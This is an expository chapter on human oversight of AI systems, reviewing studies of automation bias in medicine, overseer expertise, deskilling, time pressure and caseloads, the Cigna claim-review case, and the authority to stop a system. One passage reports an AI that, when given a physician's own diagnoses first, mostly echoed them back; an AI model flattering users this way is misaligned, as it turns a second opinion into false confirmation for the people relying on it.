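An overseer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer still has to decide which to trust. That takes expertise, which can mean three things. Task skill is the ability to do the work without the system, as when a radiologist finds a bleed on an unmarked scan. Knowledge of the system's failures helps her decide where to look harder. For example, she might know that the tool tends to miss thin bleeds next to the bone. Training in oversight covers habits that apply to any AI system, such as checking its output against the original data.

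People often have one kind of expertise without the others. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may not know where a tool installed last week goes wrong. The engineer who built the tool may know its weak points but be unable to read a scan. Someone who has just finished a general course on AI may lack both skills. An organisation that asks for "qualified" overseers should therefore say which kind of expertise it means.

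### Skill at the task

Experienced people resist wrong suggestions better than beginners do, but they still accept many of them. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) divided the 27 radiologists by experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
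| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups looked almost identical when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that observed its radiologists only in those cases couldn't tell which of them could catch the tool's errors.

Every rating in this experiment came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) did collect unaided answers in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and asked whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. The participants then saw the photographs again with suggestions from an invented AI, which was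 wrong about three of them, and those three were also harder than the rest.

| Clinical experience | Correct alone, on the three photographs | Correct with the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors did best in both rounds, but their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's. Because they started with more right answers, they lost only about a third of them, while the students lost about half of theirs. The test used only three photographs, so other images might have given a different pattern.

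The participants were also poor at judging when to defer to the AI, and changed their answers about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. They went from right to wrong in 54% of the cases where only they had been right (174 of 322), and from wrong to right in 51% of the cases where only the AI had been right (784 of 1,530). Their overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the AI was usually right.

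Experience protected readers much better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without it. Both groups did equally well without the AI, so better unaided reading of these scans can't explain the difference. The experts may have known that some harmless variations in the arteries look like aneurysms. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

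Student and qualified radiographers showed a similar contrast. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. When an abnormality was present, the AI's feedback improved the qualified radiographers' accuracy but not the students'. Incorrect feedback helped neither group. Each participant saw only three examinations, so this is weak evidence about any one person's skill.

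### Do experts reject good advice?

Experts might also be too sure of themselves to accept a correction. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of all decisions, the endoscopists' final diagnosis was wrong despite correct AI advice. Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than the others to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with.

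That finding rests on five such changes by experts and six by non-experts, and only four of the 22 endoscopists were experts. A broader count shows almost no difference between the two groups. When the AI was right, experts and non-experts both finished with a wrong diagnosis 19% of the time. When the AI was wrong, experts gave up 5 of 18 correct diagnoses (28%) and non-experts gave up 15 of 52 (29%).

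The two groups may have been too alike to reveal much about expertise, because without the AI the experts were right 71% of the time and the others 68%. The experts were more confident whether or not they were right, so a hospital shouldn't choose its overseers by how sure they sound.

### When the error is flagrant

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated a mannequin that stood in for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their choice. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. One would have greatly increased the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

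The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. These rates give a d' of about 1.5 and a slightly negative criterion, which means the physicians could tell unsafe recommendations from safe ones fairly well and leaned slightly toward stopping a recommendation. Including cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%.

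That readiness would be expensive if unsafe recommendations were rare. If 20 in every 1,000 were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 17 of them along with 284 safe ones. (Stopping a "safe" recommendation isn't always a mistake, because intensive care doctors disagree about the best dose. The participants' own first choices varied widely.)

Junior physicians asked for another opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. Partly as a result, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors 91%. A less skilled person can therefore be an adequate overseer if they know their limits and a more skilled colleague is available.

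When the AI's advice was unsafe, the physicians looked at its screen more, according to eye-tracking glasses that worked for half of them. They didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor, so they probably recognised a dangerous dose from what they already knew. This may be why they did so much better than the radiologists with the mammograms. An extreme dose looks wrong to anyone who knows the usual range, whereas the wrong category for a mammogram can look plausible. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses could have made the physicians look better than they would in practice.

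### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

Skilled overseers may still make a system worse if the AI is more skilled than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

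Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 means the two averages are half a standard deviation apart.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in experiments where people were better alone | +0.46 |
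| The same, in experiments where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI generally improved people's performance, but a person improved the AI's performance only when that person was better at the task. When the AI was better, letting a person make the final decision usually lowered performance. Oversight can reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy, but it won't necessarily do so.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one group of researchers who had people spot fake hotel reviews in one task and classify images of birds in another. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same in both.

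| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Disagreements settled correctly (estimate) | 60% | 86% |
| The same, if people always sided with the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

The last two rows are rough calculations that assume people and the AI made mistakes independently, and that people changed their answer only when the AI disagreed with them. On these assumptions, people who judged hotel reviews would have done better by always deferring to the AI. People who judged birds chose between their own answer and the AI's far better than any fixed rule would have. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed explanation that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

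The type of participant made no significant difference across the experiments. A professional title may therefore matter less than whether the person outperforms the AI they oversee on the task they oversee it doing. An organisation can test this by giving the person and the AI the same cases separately. The average of −0.23 is probably a little too negative, because chance often inflates the better of two measured scores.

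Newer studies mostly agree. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis from the same team, found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The first figure comes from 1,955 comparisons, but only 171 of them also tested the AI by itself, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything to the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which Liu and colleagues found that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

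*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested physicians on written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Most of what the model could contribute on these cases therefore did not reach the physicians' final answers. Written cases favour the model, though, since a doctor with a real patient also has to find out which facts matter.

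People working with an AI stronger than they are can still do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than both. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. However, they were using the AI to work out answers, which is a different job from approving or rejecting answers it has already given.

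Another possibility is to divide the work so that the person decides only the parts they do better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but far too uncertain to show whether this works.

### Knowing where the system fails

An overseer who is worse than the AI on average can still improve its results by intervening only where the AI tends to fail, but the overseer has to know where that is.

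*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a failure pattern that a hospital could teach. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, once with an AI's predictions and once without. They detected 89% of invasive cancers with the AI and 83% without it. But in 19 readings, the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer, and all 19 involved the same six slides. Some of these slides showed tissue that had been crushed or cut at an angle, and one had cancer beneath a normal-looking surface.

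The AI had labelled its predictions for all six slides as low-confidence. Less experienced pathologists followed some of these predictions anyway, and so read a cancer as a mild abnormality or as normal. Specialists also made mistakes on these slides, but less serious ones. In five readings, pathologists using the AI missed a cancer they had found without it. A low confidence score is a reason to look again, but the reader still needs enough skill to see what the AI missed.

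In the Barrett's oesophagus study, the AI highlighted suspicious tissue on the video, and the warning sign was a flickering highlight. The highlight was steady in 82% of the cases in which endoscopists corrected a wrong diagnosis, but in only 37.5% of those in which they replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one. Endoscopists who knew this could give less weight to a flickering highlight. Roser and colleagues noticed the pattern while analysing the results, so someone should test it on new videos before teaching it.

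People can also learn a system's weaknesses from experience if they find out when it was wrong, but most experiments don't give them that chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback about the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

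Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. When people got both, they and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the plausible range included zero). When people got explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than that (g = −0.31). Explanations may become useful only after people have learned which kinds accompany wrong answers.

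This comparison is between studies, none of which varied feedback within a single experiment. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study features one at a time. If feedback does have this effect, the discouraging averages in the previous section describe newcomers to a system better than people who have worked with it for a year and seen its mistakes.

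Feedback is hardest to arrange for the cases an overseer most needs to learn from. If a pathologist overrides an AI's diagnosis of cancer, a biopsy result may show who was right, but nobody checks a slide that both called healthy. A hospital can provide some of the missing feedback by sending a second expert a random sample of cases where the pathologist and the AI agreed, then telling the pathologist the result.

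Overseers also need to know how a system fails in the place where they use it. The AI in Rainey's study had done well on its developers' test images, but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations. A radiographer who relied on the test results would have trusted it far too much. An update can make what overseers know out of date, so the hospital would need to tell them what had changed and let them practise on new examples.

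### Training in oversight

Many organisations respond to human error by offering a course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, is the main trial of physicians who had taken such a course. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

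Half of the physicians had access to AI recommendations without errors and scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other half received six recommendations, three of which contained errors planted by the researchers, and scored 73.3%. The estimated difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points. The harm on the flawed cases was probably larger, because the average also covers the three cases with sound advice. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants did so.

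The physician Azra Bihorac describes one of the planted errors in *When you work with intelligent machines* (2026). A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a different, usually fatal disease, and cited a test of muscle activity that wasn't in the case notes. A physician with the task skill to interpret the antibodies could have caught the error. A physician without that skill could still have caught it by checking the AI's evidence against the notes, a habit that a course can teach.

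The trial shows that physicians could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give flawed recommendations to some physicians in each group.

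An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same gap, because both groups of physicians had taken the training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The trial therefore supports giving these physicians the model, but it provides little evidence about the value of the training.

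Trained physicians do better when they also see a rating of the AI's advice on the case in front of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. Some saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each of its recommendations, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. If all the models shared a mistake, the traffic light would show green beside a wrong answer.

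Training might work better if it taught specific habits. For example, in a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, which Bihorac also describes, physicians asked an AI for its opinion on a diagnosis. When they gave it their own list of three diagnoses first, its answer included all three 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when the AI answered first. An overseer who wants a second opinion should therefore avoid revealing their own, or at least not treat the AI's agreement as confirmation. The analysis covered only 58 exchanges, and the order made no significant difference to the physicians' scores.

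Dratsch suggests teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Roser and colleagues recommend reviewing examples of common failures and practising in simulations with immediate feedback. Such training seems more promising than a general lecture on AI's limits because people practise the same decision they will face at work, but neither group tested its recommendations in these experiments.

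### Losing the skill that oversight needs

Even a highly skilled overseer may lose that skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice its human supervisor needs. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators who used to control a process by hand now watched a computer do it.

Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people keep their knowledge of a process by controlling it and seeing the results, so the operator who takes over is out of practice. The situation is also likely to be unusual, since the computer could have handled an ordinary one, and so to demand more skill than running the process by hand used to.

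Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by doing it, but their successors would not have that chance. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

A radiologist who used to read 5,000 scans a year alone would get only 100 chances a year to practise if she looked closely only at the 2% on which she and the tool disagree. With so little practice, her skill relative to the tool would fall even if the tool never improved, and the meta-analyses suggest that this relative skill largely determines whether she adds anything.

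In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a test of deskilling at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients were comparable, doctors working without the AI missed adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100 than before the tool was introduced.

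The fall was too large for chance to explain easily, but the study was observational and the AI may not have caused it. The study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and had no comparison group of centres that hadn't introduced it. Critics of the deskilling interpretation have also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose sharply, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

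The speed of the decline is another reason for caution. The doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth in three months, even though they were experienced and kept performing colonoscopies, some of them without AI. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in that time. They may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark polyps and searched less actively when it was off. That habit could reverse quickly, so measuring the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help to tell the two explanations apart.

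Evidence from a single session shows no loss of skill. Some of Roser's endoscopists judged the videos first with AI and then without it, and their confidence fell but their accuracy didn't. This is a weak test because they had already seen the videos with the AI's help.

AI may affect people differently if they haven't yet learned the skill. Bihorac describes an experiment in China in which researchers randomly assigned fourth-year medical students to work with an AI that gave answers, an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning, or no AI. A week after losing access to the tools, the students faced one difficult case. Among those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked alone.

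Even the students who could ask the AI for answers did no worse than those without AI, which suggests that AI doesn't always prevent learning. The result also supports the claim that a tool teaches more when it makes people do the reasoning themselves. But one case is weak evidence for either conclusion, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students.

AI can be worth using even if it causes deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. These gains are larger than the 6-point loss in Poland, so patients could benefit overall as long as the tool is available and working. The loss would matter when the tool breaks down or misses a polyp that only the doctor could notice.

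The obvious remedy is regular practice without the AI. Suppose the AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 9 percentage points and a clinic turns it off for one colonoscopy in ten. About one more patient in every 100 would then leave with an undetected adenoma. To make up for this, practising without the AI would have to raise detection in the other 90 patients by one percentage point. Practising on recorded videos with known diagnoses would avoid the risk to patients and give doctors immediate feedback, but it would train them only to recognise polyps, not to steer the camera to find them.

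## Time pressure and workload

An overseer who can recognise an error also needs enough time to do it. Some overseers face a deadline on each case, like a driver who has two seconds to take the wheel. Others have a heavy caseload, with no deadline for any single case but 200 to finish by five o'clock. Some systems act faster than anyone can respond. If a trading program sends a ruinous order within a millisecond, the person watching it only finds out afterwards.

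Hiring more overseers reduces each person's caseload but doesn't make anyone react faster. An overseer of the trading program cannot intervene in time, so the firm would have to either slow the program down, for example by holding large orders until a person approves them, or build in limits that the software enforces automatically.

### What a quota leaves time for

The effect of a heavy caseload is partly simple arithmetic:

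share of cases read in full = length of shift / (number of cases × time to read one in full)

A reviewer who works for seven hours and needs six minutes to read a case properly can read 70 cases. The last column shows what happens if the organisation also wants the reviewer to glance at each remaining case for at least 30 seconds.

| Cases per shift | Average time per case | Share read in full | Share read in full if the rest get a glance |
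|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 140 | 3 minutes | 50% | 45% |
| 210 | 2 minutes | 33% | 27% |
| 420 | 1 minute | 17% | 9% |
| 840 | 30 seconds | 8% | 0% |

With 840 cases, the glances take up the whole shift. The organisation can then record 840 reviews although nobody has read a single case.

These shares also limit the proportion of errors a reviewer can catch. If an error shows up only on a full reading and the reviewer chooses cases at random, even a flawless reader with 210 cases will catch no more than a third of such errors. To do better, the reviewer has to guess well about which cases to read. The limit tightens as AI systems produce more output for the same number of reviewers.

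### What people do when they are hurried

People with less time tend to rely more on an automated system, but it is less clear that they accept more of its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the output of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

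| Viewing time | Correct alone | Correct with the system | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

When people had the least time, the system helped them most and they changed their answers more often. But hurried people made more mistakes of their own, so they disagreed with the system more often. By a rough estimate, they gave way to the system in about 45% of disagreements after two seconds and 42% after ten. Most of the extra reliance therefore seems to come from worse first answers rather than greater deference.

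When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy was 44% lower than their unaided accuracy after two seconds of viewing, 45% lower after five and 31% lower after ten. These drops didn't differ significantly in statistical terms, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with easier faces, found a similar overall pattern that also wasn't significant.

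Professionals also moved closer to an AI's answers under a deadline. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images, but could still answer after it ran out. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

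The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI's|)

Reliance is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its figure. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. Some of that rise may not be deference. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers anyway, and if hurried estimates vary more, measured reliance goes up. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later report on the same experiment, divides participants into four levels of experience. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, about as much as the countdown raised it.

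Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. The judgement was whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the sample, which matters for some genetic tests. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the person was wrong to begin with, so the rate was higher than 7% among assessments where wrong advice followed a correct judgement. Some of the 38 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the effect of the advice.

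In those 38 cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure worsens automation bias. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

An AI can also repeat the overseer's own mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this with the same 28 people in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. When participants had started with a wrong estimate, they gave the AI's figure more weight if it was close to theirs and wrong in the same direction. The countdown seemed to weaken this tendency slightly. The tendency is still a problem for oversight, because an overseer who makes the same mistakes as the system can take its output as confirmation that she is right.

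### Rushing with time to spare

A time limit can do damage even when it gives people enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice, and answered again. The advice was wrong half the time. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct decision. In one condition, they got the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each mistake.

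Without a time limit, people took about 30 seconds per review, so most could have kept their usual pace under the time limit. They sped up to about 20 seconds when timed, and their accuracy fell slightly. Among those who saw AI-written explanations, people with the time limit became significantly worse at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice. One participant reported simply going with the AI's decision on the timed reviews.

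The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The task may explain this, since people detect fake reviews only slightly better than chance. Extra time helps when there is something to find and the person knows how to find it.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used logic puzzles that people could solve by working through them. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants under pressure saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

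In an experiment where 316 people solved puzzles with an AI's help, time pressure made participants who saw the AI's answer first accept more of its wrong or second-best answers. Under time pressure, they were also faster and relied more on such answers than participants who solved the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, but accuracy was similar in both groups. Without time pressure, the researchers found no clear differences between the groups.

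Having overseers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is the popular remedy for automation bias, but it takes longer, which is a problem when time is short. In an experiment with 159 people, participants under time pressure took 39 seconds per puzzle if they saw the AI's answer first and 56 seconds if they judged first. At those speeds, a person could finish about 31 puzzles in a 20-minute session by seeing the AI's answer first, or about 21 by judging first. A manager who introduces judging first without reducing the quota would make the time pressure worse.

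In the smaller experiment, the clocks also switched on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the clocks kept working fast after the clocks disappeared. If overseers behave the same way, they may not slow down right away when their caseload is cut.

All of these experiments limited the time for each case, although Swaroop's also limited the time for the whole session. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually have a volume of specimens to get through by a deadline. That might be easier, because people can save time on simple cases and spend it on hard ones. But Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a limit on the total time did more harm than a limit on each case. The experiments may therefore understate the effect of a heavy caseload.

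### Why deferring can raise accuracy and weaken the check

When a system is usually right, a hurried person who defers to it may make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the system's errors. Suppose a reviewer with enough time catches 60% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 6% of its correct outputs, while the same reviewer in a hurry catches 20% of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct outputs.

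| Per 1,000 outputs | Enough time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong on 50: errors missed | 20 | 40 |
| System wrong on 50: needless overrides | 57 | 19 |
| System wrong on 50: final accuracy | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| System wrong on 200: errors missed | 80 | 160 |
| System wrong on 200: needless overrides | 48 | 16 |
| System wrong on 200: final accuracy | 87.2% | 82.4% |

Hurrying makes the reviewer worse at telling errors from correct outputs (d' falls from about 1.8 to 1.2) and doubles the number of errors missed. Yet when the system is wrong on 50 outputs, hurrying improves accuracy, because it prevents 38 needless overrides and lets only 20 more errors through. A manager who tracked accuracy would therefore conclude that the faster pace was working, even though it does more harm overall if a missed error is more than about twice as harmful as a needless override.

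With these rates, the loss from hurrying shows up in the accuracy figures only if the system gets worse and is wrong on more than about 9% of outputs. An organisation that chose its quota while the system was working well would then do too little checking when it most needed it.

More time isn't always enough. In the face-matching experiment, even people who had ten seconds were far less accurate than the system they were checking.

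### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Records of review time can show that a quota leaves reviewers no time to check. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the US health insurer Cigna's use of a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can refuse payment on medical grounds.

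According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that about 50 claims took 10 seconds. Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

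At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. In that time, the doctors could have given five-minute reviews to only 1,200 claims, or 1 in 250, with no time left for the others. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Over 40 eight-hour working days, that is less than 10 seconds per claim, even if the doctor did nothing else.

Cigna rejects the reports as misleading. In a statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". On a page setting out its position, Cigna makes several further points:

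- The process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks.
- The denials amount to less than 1% of all claims.
- The review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care.
- Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal.
- Medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and have no incentive to deny them.

A person can approve the output of a simple rule without checking it, so it makes little difference here whether PxDx counts as AI. The 94% figure describes claims that the software paid automatically, so it isn't evidence about the doctors. Cigna gave no different figure for how long the doctors took, either on its page or in the four objections it later sent to reporters, which ProPublica summarised in May 2023.

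The recorded time is strong evidence that doctors didn't examine most of these claims individually, but it doesn't show that the denials were wrong. A good rule could give the right result for nearly every claim without a doctor's help, and Cigna's doctors could have checked the rule itself before using it. Someone would have to read a random sample of the refused claims in full to find the error rate. Appeals can't replace that sample, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

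Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a recorded time that short shows that the reviewer did not read it. A long recorded time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did, because a file can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else.

In March 2025, a federal judge let part of a lawsuit against Cigna proceed because, according to Courthouse News, the company itself requires a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs amend them. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

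### Minimum times, smaller caseloads and routing

A minimum review time would stop anyone from approving 50 cases in 10 seconds, but none of the experiments above tested one. The closest evidence is mixed. Haduong and Smith's participants took longer when mistakes cost them money, but they didn't become more accurate. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which giving people more time made them less anchored to an AI's recommendation. A minimum time probably helps most when the reviewer has a specific check to do, such as comparing a claim with the patient's file.

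The time required for each case also has to fit the caseload. If the reviewer with 210 cases must spend six minutes on each, the work takes 21 hours. The organisation then has to hire two more people, let cases wait, or leave some unreviewed.

A caseload cap deals with the quota directly. In the example, the cap would be 70 cases per shift, or fewer with breaks. The experiments didn't vary caseload, so they can't show where to set a cap or how much it would improve the catch rate. Ancker's study of clinicians found no clear link between the number of patients they saw and how often they accepted reminders, but accepting reminders is a different task from catching errors. An organisation could test a cap by giving some reviewers fewer cases than others and comparing how many known errors each group catches.

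Routing sends reviewers only some cases so that they have time to read them properly. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors when hurrying through all 210 cases and 60% when reading 70 in full. Routing then catches more errors only if the selected 70 cases contain more than half of all the errors. If the 70 were chosen at random, they would contain about a third of the errors, and the reviewer would catch fewer than by hurrying through all 210.

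Yan's experiment tested a form of routing, and it didn't help people block more of the unrequested actions. But the participants weren't short of time, so routing had little time pressure to relieve. An organisation that uses routing should also have someone read a random sample of the cases that bypass review, because otherwise it can't tell whether the selected cases still contain most of the errors.

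## Authority and means to stop the system

An overseer can notice an error, understand it and still be unable to stop it. The authority to stop a system has four parts:

- formal permission to intervene, without first having to find someone more senior
- a technical means of intervening that works
- enough time for the intervention to take effect before the harm occurs
- no penalty for intervening in good faith, even if the system turns out to have been right

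Suppose an AI system controls the pump that gives a sedative to a patient in intensive care. At three in the morning, a nurse sees that the pump is about to give ten times the usual dose. She knows this is wrong and wants to stop it.

| What she lacks | What happens |
|---|---|
| Permission | Only a doctor may pause the system, and the doctor on duty is in the operating theatre |
| Working means | She presses "pause", which freezes the display but leaves the pump running |
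| Time | The pump takes a minute to respond, and the dose goes in before then |
| Freedom from penalty | A manager reprimanded the last nurse who paused the system needlessly, so she waits for another reading |

The patient gets the overdose whether the nurse lacks permission to stop the pump, fears being penalized for stopping it, has no working way to stop it, or has too little time. Permission and penalties affect whether she decides to act, while means and time affect whether her action works. A written policy can give her permission, but the hospital also has to test the stop button, time how long the pump takes to stop, and notice how managers treat nurses who use the button.

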